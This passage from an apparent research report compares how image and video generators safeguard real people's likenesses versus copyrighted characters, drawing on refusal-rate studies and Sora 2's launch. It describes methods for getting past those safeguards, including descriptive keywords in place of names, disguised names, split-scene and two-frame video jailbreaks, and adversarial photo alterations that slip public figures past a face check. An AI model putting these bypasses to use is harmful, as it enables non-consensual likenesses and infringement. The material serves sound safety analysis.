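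The two Imagen models also give the clearest evidence that safeguards for characters don't transfer to real people. Across all prompt types, superheroes and villains were the only category they refused more than 5% of the time, and they refused it more than three times as often as any other. Whatever blocked some superheroes hardly affected cartoon and video game characters, which resemble superheroes much more than celebrities such as Daniel Craig or Taylor Swift do. Google may have written a narrow rule for characters belonging to a few owners, but it hasn't published enough for anyone outside the company to check.

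Models from the same company had similar overall refusal rates, which led Hoag and colleagues to suggest that companies share filters between products or set a common policy. The similarity doesn't hold within categories. Refusal rates for described celebrities, for example, differ by 38 percentage points between Amazon's two models. Across all prompt types, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused logos most often, at 24%, while the Amazon and Runway models rarely refused them.

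The researchers expected lists of names to favour the best-known people and characters, but the models refused mainstream entries only about 1.2 times as often as less mainstream ones. Recognisable content appeared 1.7 times as often for the mainstream entries, perhaps because the generators reproduce them, and the judge identifies them, more reliably. Refusal and occurrence rates were similar for Eastern and Western entries.

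### Daniel Craig, Wonder Woman and the Apple logo

Hoag and colleagues illustrate their results with three galleries, for the actor Daniel Craig, Wonder Woman and the Apple logo. Each shows how all fourteen models responded to four of the prompt types, for a total of 56 attempts per gallery.

| Subject | Refusals | Pictures with recognisable protected content | Pictures without it |
|---|---|---|---|
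| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

Of the three, the models refused Wonder Woman most often but produced a successful likeness least often for Craig. When they did return a picture, the subject was recognisable in 98% of cases for Wonder Woman, 65% for Apple and 39% for Craig. In more than half of all attempts to depict Craig, a model accepted the request but the judge did not recognise him in the picture.

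The prompts probably explain much of this. Half of the 56 requests left out Craig's name. The 30-word description gives him a tall, lean build, short dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jaw and some stubble, which fits thousands of men and gets Craig's fair hair wrong. Wonder Woman's description makes a worse mistake by calling her blonde, but it also lists the distinctive parts of her costume, and a few of those are enough to identify her. Nobody can describe a face that precisely in 30 words. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that their method produced rather generic descriptions of some celebrities, which could account for the low occurrence rate.

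The researchers also mention other explanations. A developer may have removed celebrities from the training data or erased their faces from the model. A company could also let the model draw the real face and then alter it before the user sees the picture. Any of these methods would protect the actor without producing a refusal, as would rewriting the prompt. The researchers note that "prompt transformations" is the only one of five safeguards in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 documentation that specifically mentions intellectual property. The judge may also have missed a likeness, since it is more likely to overlook people who are less familiar to it.

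The three open models had no filters. With keyword prompts, which leave out the name, they produced something recognisable for only 3% of the celebrities on average, compared with 55% of the superheroes. For the eleven commercial models, the averages were 8% and 44%. Vague prompts and weak knowledge of faces therefore seem able to explain most of the gap when the name is missing. Filters may still have blocked some celebrities, particularly in the commercial models that draw faces well. Hoag and colleagues say that only an experiment switching the safeguards on and off could establish their effect, and none of the companies lets outsiders do that.

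The comparison is more reliable when prompts name the person, because the results don't depend on vague descriptions. With these prompts, Amazon and Runway refused both celebrities and characters, the Imagen models rarely refused celebrities, and the open models refused neither group.

### Public figures and copyright in video tests

Most research on video generators measures how well attacks get past the safeguards, and much of it uses the same collection of prompts, *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Real users wrote 2,325 of its 4,400 prompts, GPT-4 generated 1,230, and the rest came from known methods of attacking image generators. Miao, Zhu and colleagues chose the prompt categories by reading the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 and surveying several dozen AI safety practitioners.

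They chose twelve categories of unsafe video: pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content, public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, illegal activities, misinformation, copyright and trademark infringement, and "temporal risk". Temporal risk covers videos whose frames look harmless individually but not in sequence. Later papers usually count its three subtypes separately, for a total of fourteen categories.

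Two of these categories roughly match celebrities and characters. "Public figures" means the unauthorised use of a famous person's likeness. "Copyright" is a looser match, because it covers any copyrighted or trademarked material, and the example in its definition is a famous brand's logo. Amazon's image models treated logos and superheroes very differently, so a single rate for both could hide a large difference. Some content about real people also falls under another category, since derogatory videos of politicians count as political sensitivity.

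In the original tests, GPT-4 looked at one frame per second and scored how well the video fitted the category's definition. Frames don't show whether anyone gave permission, so in practice GPT-4 has to decide whether a famous person or someone's intellectual property appears. Miao and colleagues noticed that weaker generators could score as safer because they misinterpreted the prompt or failed to draw what it described. The same problem arose with Daniel Craig.

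Four later papers report attack success rates for both categories on the same commercial models. DIVA, tested in *The Price of Consistency* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), splits a forbidden request between a reference picture and a text prompt. SceneSplit (Lee, Park and colleagues, *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, 2025) spreads a request over several scenes. SPARK (Ying, Chen and colleagues, *SPARK*, 2025) suggests forbidden content through sound and mood. The two-frame attack (Chen, Ying and colleagues, *Two Frames Matter*, 2026) leaves most of the action for the model to fill in.

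Lee and colleagues left public figures and copyright out of their own results, explaining that splitting and rewording a request dilutes the features that identify a particular person or character, so the model often draws someone who only vaguely resembles the target. The SceneSplit figures below come from Li and colleagues, who repeated the attack with 20 prompts per category on each commercial model. The SPARK and two-frame tests used 50. The plain prompts are the benchmark's requests without the attack.

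| Attack | Model | Plain prompts: public figures | Plain prompts: copyright | Attack: public figures | Attack: copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVA | Grok Imagine | 50% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| DIVA | Hailuo 2.3 | 5% | 25% | 70% | 75% |
| DIVA | Sora 2 | 25% | 55% | 45% | 70% |
| SceneSplit | Grok Imagine | 50% | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| SceneSplit | Hailuo 2.3 | 5% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| SceneSplit | Sora 2 | 25% | 55% | 35% | 75% |
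| SPARK | Pixverse V5 | 8% | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| SPARK | Hailuo 02 | 10% | 2% | 28% | 28% |
| SPARK | Kling 2.1 | 6% | 4% | 28% | 24% |
| SPARK | Seedance 1.0 Pro | 8% | 0% | 22% | 16% |
| Two-frame | Pixverse V5 | 8% | 2% | 30% | 28% |
| Two-frame | Hailuo 02 | 10% | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Two-frame | Kling 2.1 | 6% | 4% | 44% | 4% |
| Two-frame | Seedance 1.0 Pro | 8% | 0% | 22% | 4% |

The table shows no consistent difference between how well models protect copyrighted material and how well they protect public figures. The attacks succeeded more often with copyright in six rows, more often with public figures in another six, and equally often in the remaining two. The first three rows alone suggest that video companies protect famous people better, because DIVA succeeded more often with copyright on all three models, although on Hailuo 2.3 the difference was one video out of 20.

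Whether the rate is higher for copyright depends largely on which research team did the test. It is higher in five of the six rows from Li and colleagues, but in only one of the eight from the SPARK and two-frame papers, which share several authors and the same plain-prompt results in these two categories. The teams tested different models, so the companies' filters could in principle explain the difference.

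Company filters are unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, because the results also differ for CogVideoX, an open model that has no built-in filters according to Chen and colleagues. With plain prompts, Ying and colleagues found copyrighted material in 2% of its videos and public figures in 8%. Li and colleagues found 86% and 60%. This difference must come from the choice of prompts, the version and settings of the model, or the judge, which was GPT-4 in one test and Qwen3-VL-30B in the other.

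Filters aren't needed to explain DIVA's higher rates for copyright either. Li and colleagues also ran the attack on five open models, including CogVideoX, Wan and LTX-Video, and it did better with copyright on every one. The gap between the categories averaged 18 percentage points on both the open models and the three commercial ones. If Grok Imagine, Hailuo and Sora 2 protected faces better than copyrighted material, their gap should have been wider than that of the open models, which have no such protection. A famous logo or costume may just be easier to reproduce than a particular face, or easier for the judge to recognise.

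Low success rates can mislead in the same way, because they don't necessarily indicate strong protection. SPARK's attack had its two lowest success rates, out of fourteen categories, on public figures and copyright for all four commercial models. These categories were also the two lowest on the three open models, where the attack succeeded with only 6% to 16% of the prompts. Both categories require a specific person or thing to appear, while a prompt for violence succeeds with any convincing fight.

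### Large gaps on Kling, Veo and Sora

Some of the differences are too large to be accidents of small samples. On Kling, the two-frame attack produced public figures for 22 of 50 prompts and copyrighted material for 2 of 50, which would fit a filter that covers copyrighted content but not real people. SPARK, tested on the same version of Kling, got copyrighted material through for 24% of its prompts, almost as often as public figures. Chen and colleagues also report results for VEIL, apparently an earlier version of SPARK, with the same nine authors and the same three parts. VEIL's rates for public figures match SPARK's exactly on all four models, but its rate for copyrighted material on Kling is 10%. If two versions of one attack can differ that much, a gap found with a single attack is weak evidence about a model's filters.

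The widest gap comes from plain prompts. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) sent six commercial models 50 unaltered benchmark prompts per category in *TrajShield*. Google's Veo 3.1 produced public figures for 84% of the public-figure prompts and copyrighted material for 12% of the copyright prompts. A model this capable can presumably draw famous logos and characters, so a plausible explanation is a filter that blocks protected material but not real people. That would also fit the Imagen results, where Google's models refused superheroes more than celebrities.

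In the same test, Sora 2 looks almost unprotected, with 92% for public figures and 74% for copyright. The 92% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's opt-in rule for real people. Li and colleagues found that Sora 2 produced public figures for only 25% of their plain prompts, compared with 55% for copyright. The two papers' results conflict on which category Sora 2 protects better. OpenAI may have changed its filters between the tests, or one of the judges may have accepted lookalikes. Until someone resolves this conflict, Veo's 84% is also somewhat doubtful.

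Researchers know very little about the filters they are attacking. Ying and colleagues studied error messages and outputs, and inferred that Pixverse and Seedance check both the prompt and the finished video, while Hailuo and Kling check only the video. This indicates when each system filters content, but not whether it uses the same filter for faces and characters. Matching success rates for the two categories wouldn't show that either, because a success rate measures only how often the whole system lets content through.

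### Two defences that researchers added themselves

Ying and colleagues also tested a defence whose workings they knew, because they added it themselves. They used GPT-4 to screen prompts for harmful intent before they reached four commercial video models, then repeated SPARK with 15 prompts per category on each model. Public figures still got through in 15 of 60 attempts, about the same share as without the extra filter. Copyrighted material got through in 6 of 60, or 10%, down from an average of 23%. With so few prompts, the difference could partly be chance, but it suggests that a general instruction to look for harm may do more to protect copyrighted material than real people.

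Zou and colleagues got a more even result with TrajShield, a defence that uses a language model to predict how a scene will develop and then rewrites whatever part of the prompt seems likely to lead to unsafe content. On Sora 2, it reduced the success rate for public figures from 92% to 22% and for copyright from 74% to 14%. On Veo 3.1, the rate for public figures fell from 84% to 10%, while the rate for copyright, already low at 12%, ended at 14%. Across all six models, public figures ended between 10% and 22% and copyright between 4% and 20%. TrajShield's designers built it for unsafe content in general and tested it on all fourteen categories, so its effect on public figures does not come from a safeguard for characters.

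## Does protection survive when the name or the picture is changed?

For characters, protection often fails when the user avoids the name. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and the caption of a Mario picture usually contains more than his name. It may mention his job, his clothes or the kind of game he appears in, and the generator learns to connect those words with the picture too. If most training pictures whose captions share a combination of words show Mario, that combination will tend to produce him, even if each word is ordinary. A filter that looks for his name won't catch a prompt that uses those words instead.

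He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, called such words indirect anchors and measured how well they work. Their test, CopyCat, covers 50 characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They ran most of it on Playground v2.5, an open image model, and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to judge whether each picture showed a copyrighted character. On a sample of 200 pictures, GPT-4V agreed with the majority of six human annotators 82.5% of the time.

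Playground produced about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with only their names. With descriptions of about 60 words that left out the names, it still produced between 21 and 24, depending on the experiment. A filter that blocked every name would therefore have done little to stop users who described the character instead.

Shorter prompts also worked. The researchers had GPT-4 suggest 50 keywords for each character, then ranked them in several ways, including by how similar each keyword's embedding was to the name's and by how often the keyword and name appeared together in large collections of training text. The best ranking came from LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures that developers often use to train image generators. Five keywords from that ranking did almost as well as a full description, 20 did better, and for some characters two generic words were enough. Captions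 predicted the results better than ordinary web text, which supports the idea that the connection between keywords and characters comes from the training pictures.

Misspelled names, though, seldom produced the character. When He and colleagues changed one random letter in each name, the model produced only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three letters changed it produced one. A misspelling could get past a simple blocklist, but the model usually wouldn't produce the character either. Many newer systems first use a language model to interpret the request, which can often work out whom a misspelled name refers to, so this accidental protection has probably weakened since 2024.

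### Rewriting the request and steering away from the name

To imitate prompt rewriting, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions that users had extracted from OpenAI's DALL·E system, adapted to emphasise copyright. The instructions have one rule for copyrighted characters and separate rules for politicians, celebrities and other real people. The rules for people also cover misspelled names and people whom the language model doesn't recognise. If the extracted text is accurate, OpenAI had to write the protection for people separately, even though the same rewriting step handled both characters and people.

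Rewriting the prompts reduced the number of characters generated from about 30 to 14. The rewritten prompts that still produced a character contained more of the top LAION keywords than those that didn't, an average of 0.67 against 0.39. This suggests that when a language model replaces Mario's name with a careful description of his clothes, it can accidentally use words that still lead the image generator to draw him.

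A generator can also use a negative prompt, which is a piece of text describing what the picture should avoid. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image *z* twice, once with the ordinary prompt *p* and once with the negative prompt *n*. It then combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z,n)+\omega\,[\,\epsilon(z,p)-\epsilon(z,n)\,]$$

When the strength ω is above 1, the result moves past the prediction for *p*, away from *n*. The arithmetic is similar to that of concept erasure, but it is applied during image generation and does not change the model's weights.

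Using "copyrighted character" as the negative prompt had no effect, and Playground still produced about 30 characters. Using the character's name and ten related keywords instead cut the number to 21, and combining this with rewriting the prompt cut it to 4. The pictures still matched the general idea of the request, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey, about as well as before. The same combination left 2 to 5 characters on three other open image models and 11 on an open video model.

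Because the general phrase failed, this safeguard is less likely to carry over to real people. A negative prompt, like a blocklist, has to name whoever it protects, so when a prompt only describes someone, the system must first work out who is meant. He et al. tested two ways of detecting prompts that describe a character, and both were more than 90% accurate, with false alarms on 3% to 4% of harmless prompts. But even when the researchers supplied the correct name themselves, Playground still drew 10 characters from descriptions, down from 21.

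In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), Sarna, Li and von Gablenz tried adding further instructions to the prompt. They work for Munich Re, a reinsurer with an obvious interest in copyright claims. Their "task instruction" asks for an original design legally distinct from copyrighted material, and their "chain-of-thought" version breaks a similar request into steps. They used the same 50 characters but had people judge the pictures. The table shows the share of characters whose pictures the judges thought infringed copyright.

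| Model | Name only | Name + task instruction | Rewritten prompt | Name + negative prompt | Rewritten + negative | Rewritten + negative + task instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 68% | 6% | 12% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 72% | 38% | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| PixArt | 66% | 60% | 32% | 44% | 10% | 4% |

Asking for originality almost solved the problem on Stable Diffusion 2 but hardly helped on the other two models. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models may have memorised the characters more thoroughly. The chain-of-thought version was usually no better, which isn't surprising, since these generators convert the prompt into embeddings rather than reasoning through the steps. The researchers think the task instruction works mainly because it specifies different shapes, colours and clothing. Pikachu, however, remained recognisable in new clothes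 and partly new colours.

The "rewritten prompt" column can also be read as the result of an attack. In this study, rewriting meant replacing the name with ten keywords about the character, which is almost exactly how He and colleagues got around a name filter. The 38% that remained for Stable Diffusion 3 after this safeguard is therefore also the success rate of a simple substitution.

Negative prompts also made the pictures less relevant to the request. For some characters, Stable Diffusion 3 returned only an empty background.

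### A cartoon family and a streamer

In *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem*, the technology news site 404 Media reports trying similar substitutions on both characters and a real person. OpenAI had recently tightened Sora 2's rules after users made clips such as Pikachu shoplifting. Sora 2 refused requests that named Nintendo's game *Animal Crossing* or the animated series *American Dad*. But it accurately imitated the game when the reporter disguised the title, and it produced a clip of the cartoon family, with recognisable voices, when the reporter described the characters instead of naming the series.

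Sora 2 also refused to show Hasan Piker, a political streamer, when the request contained his name. When the reporter disguised the name, it produced a man who didn't look exactly like Piker but had the same glasses and similar hair, facial hair, voice and background.

The prompt filter failed in all three cases, so the weakness isn't limited to characters. The difference was in what the generator produced afterwards. One explanation is that faces are harder to reproduce without a name, as Hoag and colleagues found when they compared descriptions of celebrities and superheroes.

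Disguising a name may also weaken its connection to the face. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four open image models the names of 1,269 people from Wikipedia and slightly altered versions of those names. The models often reproduced the faces of very famous people, such as Jodie Foster, but an altered name generally produced an invented face. The models treated the names of the least famous people in the set much like made-up names. Sora 2's imitation of Piker falls somewhere between a real face and an invented one, as might happen if the disguised name were still partly connected to his face.

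OpenAI's own safeguards could also explain the result. A rewriting step like the first Sora's could turn a request for Piker into a request for a man with his hair and glasses. The approximate face would then mean that a safeguard had partly worked. One clip isn't enough to tell, and OpenAI didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

### When does a resemblance count as a likeness?

Software that compares faces can only say how similar they are. Alper and colleagues score a generator's pictures of a person by converting each face into an embedding and averaging its similarity to the embedding of a real photograph:

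$$s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\cdot e_{\text{real}}$$

Here *k* is the number of pictures, four in the experiments, and each embedding has length 1, so the products are cosine similarities. The score rises gradually as the faces become more alike, and no value cleanly separates Hasan Piker from a stranger. A company that uses such a score as a filter therefore has to choose a threshold. One low enough to catch the approximate Piker would also block many men who happen to look like him, and a high one would let the clip through.

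The score also leaves out much of what made the clip recognisable, because face-matching software typically crops the picture to the face and doesn't analyse the background or the voice. People who watch Piker's stream use the face, background and voice together, and many would probably know who the man was supposed to be. A clip can therefore contain someone's likeness even if face-matching software finds no match. If the clip showed him endorsing a product or taking a bribe, whether viewers believed it was him would matter more than how closely the face matched his.

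For characters, the answer depends more on particular design features than it does for real people. Many courts ask whether two characters are substantially similar. According to He and colleagues, a character's distinctive features together define it. In their example, the earliest version of Mickey Mouse had entered the public domain in the United States when they wrote, but a later version with white gloves had not. Adding gloves could therefore make a lawful picture infringing. The law has no comparable list of design features for a human face.

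Some researchers deliberately train filters to ignore resemblance. *InGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard inside an image generator and tests it on five protected characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. Its benchmark treats other copyrighted characters as harmless and tests whether the system can distinguish a protected character from one that only looks similar. This makes sense for a company that has to protect a specific list of characters. The same standard applied to people would allow an approximate likeness of Piker. It also prevents protection for one character from extending to another.

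### Can filters repair a model trained on the content?

404 Media argues that filters can't really fix the problem for OpenAI. It says Sora 2 can imitate *Animal Crossing* only because footage of the game was in its training data, and that users will keep finding prompts that reproduce it. To stop them, in its view, OpenAI would have to remove the copyrighted material and retrain the model, but the model needs that material to work at all. 404 Media concedes that OpenAI might get the problem under control with longer lists of banned phrases and more checks on finished videos.

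The research supports that concession. By combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts, He and colleagues reduced the number of recognisable characters by more than 80% on every image model they tried, without retraining the models.

Checking the picture itself should help more against rewording, because it doesn't depend on the user's choice of words. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) describes a way to do this while the picture is still forming. At each step, a diffusion model can estimate the finished picture. The method compares the CLIP embedding of that estimate with a library of forbidden concepts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it adjusts the prompt's embedding and starts the picture again from the same noise.

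The new method was tested on ten characters, including Mickey Mouse, Elsa and Sonic, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Without a safeguard, 83.5% of the pictures showed the requested character. Rewriting the prompt reduced this to 8.5%, and the new method reduced it to 4%, or to 0% with more computation. The new method also interfered less with characters it wasn't meant to block. These were recognisable 84% of the time without a safeguard, 80% with the new method and 64% with prompt rewriting. Because the method is this selective, it offers little accidental protection to anyone outside the library.

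The result doesn't show that such a filter could protect everything. Sakurai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss indirect requests, partly because CLIP's outputs are ambiguous. Adding one artist's style to a library that already contained nudity and two characters also made ordinary pictures noticeably worse. A commercial service would need to protect thousands of characters and many more people.

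*Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) reports an attack on the commercial video models Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance and Kling that produced copyrighted material for only 14% to 30% of its prompts, compared with 82% to 94% for gore. As with the earlier attacks, the low rates don't necessarily mean the filters are strong. Even plain requests for copyrighted material succeeded only 10% of the time on Sora 2, far less often than in other teams' tests. Nobody can therefore tell from these figures whether OpenAI's filters improved after 404 Media's test.

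404 Media also overlooks ways of changing a model without retraining it from scratch. Concept erasure can remove many characters from the weights, though descriptions and further training can bring some of them back. Even if filters stopped Sora 2 from ever producing another recognisable cartoon, they would not address the article's complaint that OpenAI used other people's work without permission to build the model.

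Removing material from the training data wouldn't be enough to protect real people, because a user can upload a photograph. Protection then depends on the reference check.

### What a face check looks for

A face check usually starts by finding a face in the picture and locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. That is enough if the rule forbids all realistic faces, as Sora 2's did for uploaded images at launch. If the rule protects only certain people, the software also has to match the face against a register of those people.

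Stylised and partial faces can cause either kind of check to fail. Software trained on photographs may not find the facial landmarks in a drawing, or may not treat the drawing as a picture of a real person. A face in profile shows only some of the landmarks, so it is harder to detect and match, and the software cannot match a face it has not detected.

One tester's experience with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 fits this explanation. In *Seedance 2.0's Public Launch*, Od reports that the system rejected photographs of real people but accepted illustrations, 3D renderings, AI-generated portraits and some profile views. Od concluded that Seedance used separate filters for words, for photorealistic faces, and for characters and brands, and that a request could trigger one without triggering the others. If that is right, neither the face filter nor the character filter protects what the other covers.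 This is weak evidence, because the article also promotes another AI service and Od had no inside knowledge of ByteDance's filters.

Accepting illustrations and AI-generated portraits makes sense if the people in them are imaginary, but they can also show real people. Local voters would recognise a good caricature of the councillor, and an AI-generated portrait of a film star shows the same face as a photograph.

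### Altered photographs of public figures

An altered photograph can also get past a face check while looking almost unchanged to a person. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested this with "adversarial examples", pictures with small, calculated changes that cause an AI system to misidentify what they show. They altered photographs of public figures so that the system would identify an invented person instead. A casual viewer could easily miss the changes, although they can be visible, especially at high resolution.

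The test used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, the developer version of the image generator Nano Banana Pro. The researchers started with one photograph each of ten public figures, including Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Barack Obama, and with ten AI-generated faces. They altered each public figure's photograph ten times, shifting it towards a different AI-generated face each time, producing 100 altered pictures. They then uploaded the pictures and asked the model to show the person in a new scene.

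| Uploaded picture | Requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Unaltered public figures | 0% |
| AI-generated faces | 100% |
| Altered public figures | 86% |

The researchers checked 15% of the pictures by hand. Most still showed the public figure, but in others some facial features had changed and the person only resembled the public figure. The 86% is the share of requests that the system accepted, so the share that produced an exact likeness must be lower. The researchers checked too few pictures to estimate reliably how much lower.

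The same public figure could come out exactly when the researchers altered the photograph towards one face and only approximately when they used another, so the difference didn't depend on who the figure was. Some of the approximate results would raise the same question as the video of Piker, except that in these cases the user had supplied a real photograph.

Zhang and colleagues think the attack works because the system uses the picture in two ways. The part that decides whether to accept the request probably relies on an embedding, which the small changes move towards that of the invented face. The part that draws the new picture follows the visible features, which still belong to Musk or Swift. They infer this from the outputs, since Google hasn't published the design.

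If they are right, a second check on the finished picture could stop many of these attacks. The generator draws a new image, which is unlikely to preserve the calculated changes exactly, so the picture a classifier checks should be an ordinary one of a famous person. The high acceptance rate suggests that Google didn't run such a check on these requests, or that the check often failed. The approximate faces would be harder to catch, for the same reason as the approximate Piker.

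The researchers are pessimistic about making the models resistant to altered pictures. They point out that a user can keep trying different alterations, so even a defence that stops 95% of attempts may not hold for long. They see more promise in changes to the surrounding system, such as cryptographic signatures that tie a photograph to the camera that took it.

In the same study, similar alterations also got explicit pictures past the safeguards of three image generators in 70% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of alteration. Zhang and colleagues didn't test pictures of protected characters, but a character filter that relies on the same kind of embedding would probably have the same weakness.

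A rule against all realistic faces should be harder to defeat in this way than a rule about public figures. Making the system mistake Musk for a stranger doesn't help if it blocks pictures of strangers too. The user would have to keep it from detecting a human face at all. That may also be possible, since the researchers got the explicit pictures through by making the system mistake them for toys.

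The 100% acceptance rate for AI-generated faces also matters for people who aren't famous. A user had to alter a photograph of Musk to get a false picture of him, but an unaltered photograph of the councillor would probably have been enough, because the model was unlikely to recognise the councillor.

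## Did protection spread when a company added it for one group first?

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a strict rule for real people and a loose one for characters. The launch is a natural experiment, a change that OpenAI made for its own reasons but that outsiders can study as if it were a test. It tests the reverse of this report's question, whether safeguards for real people also protect characters. If protection spreads by itself, a system built to refuse living actors should also have refused a fair number of characters. It evidently didn't, because videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu were circulating widely within days.

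ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 is a less clear case. In February 2026 it generated both characters and film stars, and ByteDance then announced safeguards for both at once, so nobody could observe one safeguard working without the other. Still, the record of who complained and what ByteDance changed helps explain how some groups come to be protected before others.

### Sora 2's first weeks

OpenAI said Sora 2 would not show recognisable public figures without their consent. Users who wanted to appear in videos could make a cameo, choose who else could use it, withdraw that permission and remove videos that featured it. Characters, however, could appear unless their owner opted out. Jackson (2025) described both rules two days after the launch in *Sora 2 Can Generate SpongeBob, Pikachu, and Other Copyrighted Characters*. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* covered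 the dispute into the next week, and VT News' *OpenAI Partners with Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA to Strengthen Sora 2 Guardrails* summarises a later agreement about actors. The table combines the three accounts.

| Who or what | OpenAI's rule at launch | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader, Spider-Man | Allowed unless the owner opted out; Disney did | Refusals, according to users |
| SpongeBob, Pikachu, Mario | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Videos |
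| Rick and Morty | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Videos, despite OpenAI's copyright filters |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Allowed, because he had opted in | Videos, some of them showing him stealing |
| Bryan Cranston, a living actor | Forbidden without his consent | Videos made without it |
| Bob Ross, a television painter who died in 1995 | Unclear | Videos, some of them offensive |

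SpongeBob has no human face, so a filter that looks for Tom Cruise's face would have nothing to match and would be expected to let SpongeBob through. A character with an actor's visible face, such as Katniss Everdeen, would be a harder test, but none of the three accounts mentions one.

OpenAI also wanted the characters to appear. According to Jackson, it told the news site Gizmodo that it saw them as a way for creators to deepen their connection with fans. If the safeguard for real people had accidentally blocked some characters, OpenAI would have had a reason to loosen it, just as researchers on concept erasure try to stop an edit from affecting other concepts. The safeguard may have tended to spread to characters, and OpenAI may have corrected this before anyone outside the company could see it.

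Disney's characters make a better test, because OpenAI protected them while leaving other companies' characters available. Users still made Mario and SpongeBob without trouble, so the protection apparently didn't spread to other companies' characters, even though these look much more like Disney's cartoons than any film star does.

The protection didn't even cover everything Disney owns. One user who asked for a "photorealistic raccoon" got a convincing imitation of Rocket Raccoon, a Marvel character owned by Disney. After OpenAI had tightened its rules, TheWrap's reporter easily made a clip of TIE Fighters, the small spacecraft from *Star Wars*, in a setting much like the films' Death Star trench. A block on the name "Darth Vader" wouldn't stop either request, since neither needs to name him.

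Jackson infers from the dates that OpenAI enforced the opt-outs by changing the general instructions that Sora 2 applied to every request, not by removing Disney's films from the training data. OpenAI had begun asking studios for their preferences only about a week before the launch, which left no time to retrain the model. The pattern of the gaps fits this inference, as do 404 Media's tests with descriptions and disguised names.

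All of this evidence consists of videos that people chose to post or journalists happened to make. Nobody counted the failed attempts, so it can't provide a refusal rate or an occurrence rate. A few clips are enough to show that a safeguard missed SpongeBob, but the claim that Sora 2 refused Darth Vader depends on users' reports, and users who found a wording that worked may not have reported it.

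### A rule for people becomes a rule for characters

Studios objected to having to opt out at all. Disney wrote to OpenAI that copyright law did not require it to opt out to keep its rights. OpenAI also did not accept a blanket request to leave out everything a company owned, so studios and talent agencies had to submit requests one by one. Alina Trapova, a copyright specialist at University College London, told TechRepublic that owners would have to specify in detail which versions of their works they objected to, a burden she called "potentially disproportionate".

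By Friday 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI was changing its policy. Altman promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". Protection did spread from people to characters at OpenAI, but because Altman decided to copy a policy. He warned that some forbidden characters would still get through and that the filters would take some iteration to work properly, so OpenAI evidently could not simply reuse its likeness filter for characters.

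The new filters were far from complete. Besides the TIE Fighters, TheWrap's reporter made a video with Godzilla dancing in the background, and clips in the style of *South Park* were still online. The following Monday, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, called for "immediate and decisive action".

An opt-in rule for characters is partly a way to start a licensing business, a difference that Altman's comparison with likeness leaves out. A company that owns a character can let users play with it in return for money, and Altman said he hoped to share revenue with owners who agreed. He described owners who were "very excited" about what he called interactive fan fiction. The rule has no such use for most private people, because nobody will pay to use their likenesses.

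### Dead celebrities and a living actor

OpenAI apparently applied Sora 2's consent rule mainly to living people. A rule that blocked every real person who hadn't consented would have blocked Bob Ross, who is dead, but Sora 2 showed him making nonsensical and offensive remarks. It also generated videos of Michael Jackson, and one video that users made to protest against the new limits showed Martin Luther King Jr. calling for an end to them.

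The difference in protection between living and dead celebrities suggests how Sora 2's safeguard worked. No classifier could have learned to separate the two groups by their faces alone, because Bob Ross's death doesn't change how he looks in a picture. Sora 2 also had to draw invented people, so it couldn't block every human face in finished videos. It must have relied on something that distinguished individuals, such as a list of names, a register of faces or a language model's information about who was alive. Fictional characters have much less in common with Tom Cruise than Ross does, so a safeguard that didn't cover Ross was unlikely to cover them.

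The safeguards failed differently with Bryan Cranston, who was alive and had not agreed to be depicted. According to VT News, OpenAI apologised for what it called unintentional generations and reached an agreement with Cranston, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and several talent agencies, including United Talent Agency and Creative Artists Agency. OpenAI promised to require explicit consent for voices as well as faces and to answer complaints faster.

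Most of that was already OpenAI's stated policy. Cranston and the union seem to have gained better enforcement and a quicker way to complain, and the agreement's promise of consent covered performers in general, not only Cranston. VT News, a news aggregator, gives only a short summary, which doesn't explain what OpenAI changed in its filters. It lists Michael Jackson among the people shown without consent but mentions no rule about who could consent on behalf of a dead singer.

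A fast complaints procedure suits an actor whose agents and union look out for fakes. The councillor would have to come across the video before complaining, and by then neighbours and voters might have seen it.

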